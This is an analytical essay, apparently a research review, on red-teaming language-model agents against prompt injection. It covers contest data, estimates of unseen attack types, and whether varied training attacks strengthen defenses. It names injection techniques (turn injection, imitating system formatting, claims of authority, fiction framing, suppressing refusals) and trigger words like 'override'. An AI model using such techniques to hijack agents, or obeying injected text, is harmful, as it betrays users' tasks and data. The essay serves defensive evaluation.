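In the contest, attacks succeeded far more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against any other model. In the retest, 45% of the attacks worked on it, fewer than on Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). These percentages are much higher than in the contest because the retest used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

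In the contest, people chose which model to attack and how often to repeat a successful attack, whereas the retest gave every model almost the same attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially weak at computer use, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. Its overall rate implies about 1,700 successful attacks, but the retest included only 344 of them because it took at most nine per scenario. This greatly reduced the influence of anyone who had repeatedly exploited one weakness. Gemini's last place therefore seems to have depended partly on what its particular attackers did.

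The rest of the ranking changed less. Claude models were still the most robust, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. The open models and Amazon's models were generally more vulnerable. The order had also been fairly stable during the contest. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against the models that had more attackers.

The retest is decent evidence that the large differences between models don't come from one model attracting better attackers. It is weaker evidence of how the models would compare against different attackers, because it reused the same people's attacks. It also scored each model partly on attacks that had already broken it, which favors the original ranking. The set included 344 such attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 for Claude Opus 4.5. Of the roughly 67 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the retest, at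 least 22 had broken it before.

Ganguli and colleagues assigned crowdworkers to models at random, which is a better design for separating the model's effect from the attacker's. Some workers were much more effective than others, but the main conclusions about which models were harder to attack stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill.

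A similar check on the Arena would recalculate every model's success rate without the most productive participant, then without the top five, then without the top ten. If the ranking stayed the same, it would depend less on a few individuals than the 88% figure suggests. Gray Swan gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, so either could run this check.

The mix of attackers probably affects attack success rates more than it affects model rankings. If the people who wrote the templates that worked on many models had not taken part, every model's rate might have fallen while the order stayed the same. A developer could still use the order to choose between two models, but would need the rate to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

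According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company takes the attacks for its own tests from its 19 public contests, and it has published reports on 78 models. If the Arena's regular players all neglect some technique, many of those reports could miss it too.

### What people with different backgrounds try

A larger crowd helps only if the additional people try different things. Ganguli and colleagues collected nearly 39,000 attacks from a crowd but saw none that asked for malicious code, even though their models had learned partly from Python code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that one model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, and the crowd's attacks included none of that type either.

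Staff knew the models better than the crowdworkers did, but they also had different incentives. Most crowdworkers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by filling in one template with different words. Hiring more crowdworkers on the same terms would probably have produced more filled-in templates.

Technical training wasn't essential in the early chatbot contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up, and the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He thinks a student without a technical background can still become competent fairly quickly. Even so, contests may be losing some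 of the variety they had when anyone could take part by chatting.

Professional red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, also seem to draw on a fairly narrow range of people. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. The 15 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) were aged 20 to 35. These samples are too small to describe the whole profession, but they give little reason to assume that a company's testers resemble its users or its attackers.

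An attacker's background most plausibly matters in prompt injection through the languages they speak. One of the 22 practitioners described models that handle each language safely alone but fail when a sentence mixes several. Someone who speaks only English is unlikely to find this weakness, and the Arena's entrants hardly looked for it.

Attackers can also draw on personal experience when trying to elicit harmful speech. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people who face stereotypes about South Korea's regional universities had 45 minutes to try to get a language model to repeat such stereotypes. They adapted prepared templates to discrimination they had experienced, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. Measuring how much their background helped would require giving outsiders the same templates and the same amount of time.

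Microsoft is among the companies that expect outside testers to notice different things, and it has formed a new alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Automated attackers can also become less varied during training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), one lost more than a third of its variety while its success rate rose.

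### Writing attacks and judging harm

People from different groups may write different attacks, or they may write similar ones and disagree about which of the model's answers are harmful. If the same people write the attacks and judge the answers, researchers can't tell which happened. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) separated the two tasks in *STAR*.

In January 2024, researchers had 225 people try to make a chatbot break specific rules. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group made about half of those attacks. They got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. When any broken rule counted, the rates were 41% and 35%, also not a statistically significant difference.

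Judges' backgrounds made a clearer difference. Members of the targeted group thought the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. The gap was wider for hate speech (50% and 41%) than for stereotypes (44% and 41%), where the difference could be due to chance. Members objected more often to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Replacing the judges could therefore change a reported attack success rate by several percentage points, even if the attacks and the model stayed the same.

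Demographics don't fully explain disagreement about harm. Ganguli and colleagues had three people other than the original attacker rate the success of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among the raters and the attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the five-point ratings to success or failure raised it only to 0.49.

Prompt-injection tests with programmed checks largely avoid this problem. For these tests, the more relevant part of Weidinger and colleagues' study is its comparison of attackers, which found that background had little effect. But two groups can succeed equally often with quite different attacks, and the study's detailed instructions left less room for background to influence what people tried.

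Weidinger and colleagues also compared the content of their conversations with Anthropic's 2022 data and with conversations from a three-day public event at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where visitors attacked eight models. The table gives each theme's share of the conversations in a sample from each source. The last column covers conversations that ordinary users had flagged because the model behaved badly.

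| Theme | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR, 2024 | Flagged by users, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | 9% | under 1% | 2% |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
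| Images and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The three red-teaming crowds look very different, but they had different tasks and models. The STAR participants wrote about bias because their instructions told them to, so the table can't show that DEF CON visitors would have behaved differently from crowdworkers with the same instructions. It does suggest that organizers can change what a crowd finds just by changing the task, which is easier than recruiting different people.

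Advice, images and software made up more than 40% of the conversations that users flagged but less than 2% of those in each red-teaming effort. Most of those users were probably complaining about ordinary failures rather than reporting attacks the crowds missed. But agents now spend much of their time on software, which was almost absent from all three efforts.

### Estimating the attack types nobody found

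Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch 100 butterflies and want to know how many species they missed. They can estimate this mostly from the species they caught only once or twice, because a survey with many such species has probably missed others.

Suppose a contest produces 100 successful attacks, and the organizers sort them into 20 types. Eight types appear once, four appear twice, and the other eight account for the remaining 84 attacks. With *f*₁ as the number of types seen once and *f*₂ as the number seen twice, an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, and that *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) analyzes, gives

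unseen types ≈ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 8² / (2 × 4) = 8

so the crowd's full range would be about 28 types. A related estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the chance that the next success will be of a new type. It is *f*₁ divided by the number of successes, or 8%.

Chao's formula is easiest to understand if all the rare types are equally common. If there are *M* of them, and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, then about *M*e^(−λ) will not appear at all, *M*λe^(−λ) will appear once, and *M*λ²e^(−λ)/2 will appear twice. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some types are rarer than others, the formula tends to underestimate how many are missing, so its result is best treated as a minimum.

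These methods can work very well on a fixed collection. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) reports an accurate estimate of the number of distinct words in a text from only 20% of it. *STADS* (2018) applies such methods to software testing, which is closer to searching for attacks than counting words is.

The formula treats the 100 successes as independent, but one prolific entrant may have sent the same type of attack 30 times, which can make the crowd's search look more complete than it is. The organizers could instead count how many people found each type, just as ecologists count the sites where a species appears when animals travel in herds. Suppose 12 of the 20 types were found by only one person each and three were found by exactly two people each. The estimate is then 12² / (2 × 3) = 24 unseen types instead of 8.

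The answer also depends on what counts as a type. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the Arena's attempts and reduce nearly 1,000 groups of similar strategies to 27. Each of these 27 strategies appeared in more than 1,000 attempts. Because none appeared only once, the estimate from Chao's method would be zero missing types. If every distinct text were its own type, nearly all would appear once and the estimate would be very large. The original groups might be a more useful level of detail, but attack types are much less well defined than biological species.

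The most serious problem is that attackers change methods when a defense stops them. Suppose the developer in the invented contest blocks the eight common types, which produced 84 of the 100 successes. If attackers kept choosing types in the same proportions, 84% of their successes would disappear. In practice, the people who had used those types would try the 12 rare ones, copy whichever worked and look for new ones. A type that appeared once in the contest could become the most common attack within a week. The 8% chance of seeing a new type would no longer apply either, because that estimate assumes people keep attacking as before.

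New attackers bring different types of attack, so an estimate of unseen types applies only to the group that was sampled, just as a survey of one forest can support an estimate of the species still hidden there but not of those in a lake. Anthropic's crowd might have produced very few role-play attacks even with ten times as many conversations, while a handful of staff found the method informally. A high estimate is therefore more useful than a low one. If many types were each used by only one attacker, that is a good reason to extend a contest, but a low estimate of unseen types could mean that the same people kept using the same methods.

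## Whether variety in the training attacks decides what a defense resists

Developers often reuse successful attacks from a test as training data. If most of those attacks rely on a few techniques, the trained model may learn to resist those techniques and little else. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once to avoid this problem. If narrow training data does limit a defense in this way, a small, varied collection of attacks should sometimes produce a better defense than a large, repetitive one.

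### A bigger collection and a weaker defense

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran while developing a training system called PIPETTE. They had two attacker programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They trained one copy of the model on all of PISmith's successful attacks and another on all of RL-Hammer's. Then they tested both copies on 40 tasks with three attacks that were new to both copies.

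| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after training, worst of three new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith had earlier looked like a stronger attacker than RL-Hammer. *PISmith* (2026) compares the two programs on 13 benchmarks against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. On one benchmark, HotpotQA-Long, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 99% of cases for PISmith and 4% for RL-Hammer. But the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, though not necessarily easier than a model trained on neither.

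Forty tasks is a small test. The gap is 20 percentage points, and if the two results were independent samples, its standard error would be

√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.106

or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about −1 to 41 points. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 11% of the time.

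Both models faced the same 40 tasks, though, so a paired comparison would be better. If the 11 tasks that broke one model were all among the 19 that broke the other, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. If the two sets didn't overlap at all, chance would produce it about 20% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for random variation in training, since training the same model twice on the same attacks can give different results.

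The larger collection did worse in three of the four setups the researchers ran. That is some reassurance that the pattern is real, but if each setup were equally likely to go either way, the larger collection would do worse in at least three of them about 31% of the time.

Even if the gap is real, variety may not explain it. PISmith's attacks came from a wider range of practice tasks (385 compared with RL-Hammer's 187), with fewer attacks per task (about 19 compared with 23). The researchers suspect that both programs reused the same few techniques across tasks, and by their own measure both collections stopped adding much variety early on. If both were narrow, the experiment is good evidence that a developer can't judge training data by the number of successful attacks, but weaker evidence that the better collection was better because it was more varied.

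PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker program an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. It also trains the defending model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Stock attack texts succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers that kept rewriting their texts for about 250 tries did better, but succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 difficult tasks against any of the three models tested. The trained Qwen model also completed slightly more of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary user tasks, 63 compared with 60 before the training.

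### How much of the benefit comes from variety

PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the way the model responds to them, so its results can't show how much each change contributes. ReTA, which He and colleagues published in June 2026, makes nearly the same two changes and tests them separately. Both studies come from the same three universities and use 40 vulnerable AgentDojo tasks, so they probably belong to one project, and PIPETTE does not independently confirm ReTA's results.

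He and colleagues first showed that training on attacks with little variety can make a model more vulnerable to attacks left out of the training. To a training set of fixed attack texts, they added attacks that RL-Hammer had generated against Qwen3-4B, which clustered on two templates, one of them AgentDojo's "Important message". After training, the model was better at resisting attacks like those in the training set. But the per-case success rate of a family of attacks from InjecAgent, which the training had left out, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

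*AutoPI* cites this increase as evidence that an attacker's narrow output also narrows the defense trained on it. But across all the unseen families of fixed texts, training lowered the average success rate from 33.3% without a defense to 19.6%, and it lowered an adaptive search program's success rate from 57.5% to 40.0%. Narrow training therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks on average, and the InjecAgent family was an exception. If each family ran on all 420 of the study's test cases, the increase was 21 cases, or about 1.6 standard errors.

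It's also doubtful that the added attacks caused the increase. The 25.7% seems to come from the model before any of this training, because the accompanying utility figures match those of the undefended model. To attribute the increase to the added attacks, one would need to compare against a second model trained only on the fixed texts.

The next experiment kept the narrow attacks but trained the model to reason about whether its next tool calls followed from the user's request, rather than only to imitate safe answers.

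| Qwen3-4B | Unseen fixed attacks | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Trained on safe answers | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Trained on safe answers with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

The first two result columns give the share of cases in which attacks succeeded. Reasoning prevented almost four fifths of the remaining successes by unseen fixed attacks, with no new techniques in the training set. This is strong evidence against the idea that variety alone decides what a defense resists. But adaptive search still succeeded in more than a quarter of cases, so reasoning didn't make variety unnecessary.

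He et al. then tested variety more directly by running RL-Hammer with and without a reward for new strategies. They divided each run into five phases of 50 training steps, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on ChatInject, a held-out family of attacks. Without the reward, the attacks became more alike over the run, and ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, the attacks became less familiar, and the rate fell from 50% to 20%.

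The trends point in the expected direction, but the endpoints are close. The best defender from the run with the variety reward did no better than the first defender from the run without it. Most of the 30-point improvement was recovery from a bad start. He and colleagues attribute that start to a worse defender checkpoint, which suggests these rates vary a lot from one training run to the next.

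Research on jailbreaks has come closer to isolating the effect of variety. According to *AutoPI*, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) found that when the number of training attacks stays fixed, models resist unseen jailbreaks better if those attacks cover more skills, the reusable components from which people build attacks. Because the number is fixed, the benefit can't come from varied collections being larger. R2D2's results also fit this finding, since training against GCG alone gave little protection from TAP.

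Earlier work cited by He and colleagues shows that new jailbreaks often recombine strategies from older ones. If so, training a defense on the known strategies gives some protection against attacks nobody has written yet. It would not help against an attack that uses a new strategy. It's also unclear how far a result about jailbreaks applies to prompt injection, where the model has to keep working on the user's task instead of refusing.

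### Why differences in wording are a poor measure

Rewarding an attacker for variety requires a way to measure it. PISmith and RL-Hammer both check for variety by comparing wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attacker models tend to exploit rewards for variety. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Its attacks still succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% of the time against GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at its success rate and variety score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

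Counting distinct texts fails to measure variety because anyone can paraphrase an attack without changing how it works. Comparing embeddings, the vectors that represent a text's meaning, works somewhat better because small changes in wording affect them less. But two attacks on the same topic can have similar vectors even if they mislead the model in different ways, and the same trick can produce very different vectors when applied to a bank transfer and a calendar entry.

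The measured variety of attacks also depends on the embedding model. *AutoPI* compares attackers by the effective number of distinct attacks among 98 successes, after hiding each attack's goal. AutoPI and its rival PIMiner tied at 9.7 with one embedding model, but with another, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AutoPI scored between 10.6 and 11.8.

ReTA compares strategies instead. A language model writes a short description of how each attack tries to redirect the agent, such as by pretending that the user's task is already finished or by presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, and the vectors form the columns of a matrix *X*. The program then looks for a small set of basic strategies *V*, and weights *A* for combining them, that minimize

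½‖*X* − *VA*‖² + α‖*A*‖₁

The first term is large when the basic strategies can't reconstruct the descriptions. The second is large when a description needs many strategies, so the program tends to explain each attack with only a few. Near-copies then share a strategy, and an attack that mixes two tricks gets a combination of two strategies.

When a new attack arrives, the program picks the strategies that best reconstruct its description, and a language model rates how fully they explain the attack on a scale from 1 to 5. The attacker gets a larger reward for attacks that the existing strategies explain poorly. Poorly explained attacks that work are added to the collection, and the program recalculates the strategies every 50 training steps. Changing capital letters should bring no reward. The attacker could still exploit errors by the model that writes the descriptions, so it is important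 to test the defender on held-out attacks instead of trusting the variety score.

### Counting techniques

A measure that learns its own strategies from each attacker's output can't easily compare attackers with one another. AutoPI, published in November 2026, uses a fixed list called PIAtlas, which its designers had introduced a month earlier in *SoK: PIAtlas*. PIAtlas sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, and ignores the goal and the place where the text appears. It has six classes, one for each decision that a model supposedly makes on the way to obeying an injection:

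- reading the text, which an attacker can interfere with by encoding it or switching languages
- deciding who wrote it, which an attacker can falsify by imitating the system's formatting
- recognizing it as an instruction and ranking it against others
- weighing the reasons to comply, such as a claim of authority or an appeal to emotion
- judging the situation, which an attacker can disguise as fiction or a simulation
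- choosing the form of the response, for example by suppressing the usual wording of a refusal

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and, in the version AutoPI uses, 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, AutoPI first tries AgentDojo's stock template. A language model then writes one attack for every sub-technique and makes up to three more attempts at each one that fails, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. AutoPI stops at the first success, so each scenario gets at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

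Technique coverage is the share of techniques with at least one successful attack anywhere in the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the text of each successful attack three times without seeing which attacker produced it, and a technique counted if at least two of the three labels agreed on it. The table gives the results on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. Climbing the Hill is an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models. AutoDojo has no overall success rate because it skips the office tasks.

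| Attacker | Scenarios broken, at equal computing cost | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the stock template | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | – | 5 | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |

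Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep but used only two thirds as many techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Of the attackers here, it would be the natural choice for measuring how often Qwen3.6-35B fails, but it would be poorly suited to finding the different ways the model can fail.

The two versions of AutoPI show the trade-off most clearly because they use the same attacking model. With 529 attempts each, the version that kept rewriting the stock template broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, and the full sweep broke 42.9% using 31. Almost all of the template version's successful attacks kept a technique from the template, and it produced no new techniques after the first 100 attempts.

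AutoPI gives better training data as the purpose of technique coverage, but it has not shown that its attacks make better training data, because it did not train a defender on them. It proposes a later experiment that would train defenders on each attacker's collection with the same training budget, then test them with held-out adaptive attackers. The PIPETTE comparison lacked such an experiment.

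### What depends on the choice of list

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas and measures them with PIAtlas, so its high score is partly built in. Labeling the texts without knowing their origin prevents AutoPI from getting credit for techniques that were planned but don't appear in them, but an attacker that works through a list will still cover more of it than one that doesn't. A rival attacker could also use several different tricks that PIAtlas counts as one.

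The size of AutoPI's lead also depends on how finely the list divides attacks. Three of the four programs in the table tie at six out of six classes, but AutoPI leads by 9 techniques and by 30 sub-techniques. Some of the lead comes from how AutoPI uses its attempts. Its lead over PIMiner shrinks to 2.5 techniques when the comparison uses 98 successes from each attacker. The lead is wider, at 26.0 techniques to 20.8, when the comparison leaves out scenarios that the stock template breaks.

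A count of techniques also gives a single success as much weight as several hundred. *AutoPI* therefore reports how much two successful attacks differ on average. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the sets of techniques in two attacks, their distance is

1 − |*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂| / |*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂|

so two attacks that share one technique out of three have a distance of about 0.67. The average was 0.75 for AutoPI's sweep, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. This measure has a bias of its own, because AutoPI's sweep uses about two sub-techniques per attack and the rivals use five or six, and shorter lists overlap less.

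On a robust model, there may be too few successful attacks to measure their variety. AutoPI's abstract reports up to 400% more coverage of classes than its rivals on Claude Haiku 5.5, but that figure compares five classes with one, and each attacker had only four to six successes.

*ASPIRE* (2026), a paper on another attacker program, instead counts each combination of harm, method and environment as a separate weakness, so the same trick in a bank and in Slack counts twice. Its results, as *AutoPI* reports them, still show the same trade-off. A version of ASPIRE that only refined attacks that already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct weaknesses. A version that only looked for new ones had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

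ASPIRE also applied its count to defenses. MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct weaknesses, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%, although PIGuard reduced the attack success rate the most. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once, so by that measure they made attacks less reliable without fully blocking any method. The measure is strict, because a method counts as working after a single success. But two quite different ways of counting agree, which makes it more believable that a defense's effect on the success rate can differ from its effect on the variety of attacks that succeed.

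### A technique that general search left unfinished

A missing technique can make a model look safer than it is. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which a model resists the best attacker that uses only class *c*. If a test covers the classes in a set *S*, and *C* is the set of all classes, then

min over *c* in *S* of *R*(*c*) ≥ min over *c* in *C* of *R*(*c*)

and the two sides are equal only if the test includes a class against which the model is weakest. Even the right-hand side is optimistic, because an attacker free to use every class can break some scenarios with one and some with another.

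Google DeepMind found a large gap of this kind in Gemini 3.8 Flash. With 150 attempts per scenario, the model resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only turn injection, text that imitates the start of a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in 36%. *AutoPI* takes these figures from the company's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

Limiting the attacker's options raised its success rate from 40% to 64% of scenarios. The general attacker could also use turn injection, so it would have done at least as well as the limited one if it had searched well. It presumably spent many of its attempts on techniques that worked less often. A developer who saw only the 40% result would have considerably overestimated Gemini 3.8 Flash's robustness, even though the test was adaptive and had a reasonable budget.

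The result complicates the case for variety in testing. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over many techniques leaves fewer for the one that works best, and AutoPI's full sweep broke fewer scenarios for the same reason. A tester who wants both variety and depth could try every technique briefly, then give the most promising ones a full budget of attempts each. Fixed benchmarks do neither, and *AutoPI* reports that the agent benchmarks researchers usually use to evaluate defenses contain attacks from only two to four of the six classes.

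### The shortcuts that trained defenses learn

If every attack in a training set comes after a legitimate request, a model can get a perfect score by rejecting whatever comes second. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* looks for three such shortcuts in models trained with StruQ and with SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta SecAlign. The test prompts are all harmless, so every refusal is a mistake.

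The first shortcut is position. The researchers put two unrelated multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection in the same prompt and recorded how often the model refused each one.

| Model | Training | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
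| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

Both kinds of training made the models less likely to answer the second question, whatever it asked. StruQ had the larger effect on Llama and SecAlign on Mistral, so the strength of the shortcut depends on the model as well as the training data. When the researchers put five questions in one prompt, a Mistral model trained with StruQ became less and less likely to answer the later ones.

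The second shortcut is vocabulary. When the researchers inserted a single word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into harmless prompts, mistaken refusals increased by up to 50%. Ordinary technical terms of similar length had no such effect. The third shortcut is topic. The trained models' accuracy dropped by up to 40% on subjects missing from the defense's training data.

These experiments measure false alarms, and a model could in principle raise many of them and still catch every attack. But a model that relies on position or vocabulary should be less likely to flag an attack without those features. Data Sentinel showed this weakness when it missed a plain request more often than the same request with well-known tricks added.

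Varied attacks make such shortcuts less useful during training, but the harmless examples have to vary too. If no harmless example contains "override", the model will still score well by rejecting every text with that word, no matter how many techniques the attacks cover.

The training attacks also have to vary in where they appear. The empty answers from Meta SecAlign's first version, for example, came from training on fake injections that were all in the same place. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which *AutoPI* cites, training to recognize injections in tool results made early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat. A training set could cover all 34 of PIAtlas's techniques and still cause either problem, because PIAtlas deliberately leaves out where the attack text appears.

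## Whether any test can speak for attackers who were not in it

No test can include every possible attacker, technique and scenario. Nasr and colleagues therefore hold that a test can prove that a defense is breakable but can't prove that it is secure against every attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the company's alignment tests, which look for bad behavior by the model itself, cautioning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

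Others think a test can also measure how much effort it takes to break a defense. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that no model is completely immune to indirect injection and that its goal was to make attacks harder and costlier. Kahn reports that entrants in Gray Swan's first jailbreak contest, in September 2024, broke chatbots from every company. Open models from Chinese labs often took only minutes to break, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. A simple pass or fail leaves out this difference, which would matter a lot to an attacker who stands to gain little from each victim.

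The critics can answer that the effort needed to break a defense depends on the attacker. Anyone can copy an attack text that works, and a better attacker needs less time to find one, so the effort measured in a test is at best an upper limit on what a skilled attacker would need.

That is a strong objection to calling a defense safe because it took 300 attempts to break, but a weaker objection to comparisons between models. If the same attackers need ten times as many attempts to break one model as another, other attackers will probably find the first model harder to break too, unless its developer fitted it to the attackers in the test.

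### From one attempt to hundreds

To measure how much effort an attack takes, a tester plots the share of scenarios broken against the number of attempts. The simplest prediction assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability *p* in every scenario, so the expected share broken after *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Results from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena can be used to check this. Dziemian and colleagues recorded about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, of which 0.5%, or roughly 60, succeeded. Spread evenly over 37 scenarios, that is about 324 attempts each, and the formula gives

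1 − (1 − 0.005)^324 ≈ 0.80

so entrants should have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%.

The most obvious explanation is that some scenarios were much harder than others. If scenario *i* has its own chance *p*ᵢ, the expected share broken is

1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

which is never higher than the formula's prediction from the average chance. Successes in an easy scenario raise the average rate, but only the first one adds a broken scenario. For example, if half of the scenarios had a 1% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.5%, but 324 attempts at each would break only 48% of them.

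The successes against Claude Opus 4.5 were clustered in certain scenarios. For their retest, Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks per scenario, which left 44, so about 16 or more of the original 60 must have come from scenarios that already had nine. Some of this clustering probably comes from entrants resending slightly changed versions of texts that worked. Entrants also chose their own scenarios, so some of the 24 unbroken ones may have had far fewer than 324 attempts.

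Extrapolating from these figures to a longer contest would be risky. With twice as many attempts, the equal-chance formula predicts that 96% of scenarios would break. If the 24 unbroken scenarios were impossible to break, the share would stay at 35%. Difficulty could also vary smoothly, with a few easy scenarios and many very hard ones. A gamma distribution, a standard curve for lopsided quantities like this, can match both the 0.5% and the 35%. It predicts 43% after twice as many attempts and 58% after ten times as many. The contest data rule out equal difficulty but can't distinguish between the other two.

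Even 324 failed attacks in one scenario are weak evidence that the scenario is safe. At 95% confidence, they rule out only success rates above about 0.9% per attempt, which is nearly twice the model's average.

The same check works on other published curves. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. Kurakin and colleagues give results for their swarm of attacking agents at two budgets. The table compares the observed success rates with those the equal-chance formula predicts from each curve's starting figure.

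| Model and attacker | Starting figure | Attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, contest entrants | 0.5% per attempt | about 324 | 80% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% at one attempt | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% at one attempt | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% at one attempt | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
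| Gemini 4 Argon, agent swarm | 13% after 150 attempts | 320 | 26% | 34% |

For the strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the single-attempt rate predicts the result of ten attempts fairly well but that of a hundred poorly. Gemini 4 Argon is the exception, because the swarm broke more scenarios than the formula predicts. The agents learn from failed attempts and share notes, so later attempts may be better than early ones. The excess is about eight scenarios out of 100, so some of it could be chance.

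Uneven difficulty flattens the curve and learning steepens it. A tester who stops after 150 attempts can't tell which effect will be larger over the next 150, so it is safest to publish the whole curve and not extend it beyond the largest number of attempts tested.

### What more rounds add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measures how much attackers gain from more rounds. The benchmark's 21 scenarios pit an attacking language model against a defending one. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can change its approach in response to the defender's replies. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker can't wear it down over a long conversation.

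When Jain and colleagues counted only the attacker's first turn, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs. When they counted all 15 rounds, attacks succeeded in 8.3% to 19.0% of runs, depending on the defender. A developer who gave each attacker only one turn would have thought all three defenders were nearly invulnerable.

It's less clear how much of the increase came from adapting. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed in 14% of runs, even if the attacker learned nothing. To separate the effect of adapting from that of repeated attempts, a tester could compare these runs with 15 unrelated opening messages per scenario, written without feedback.

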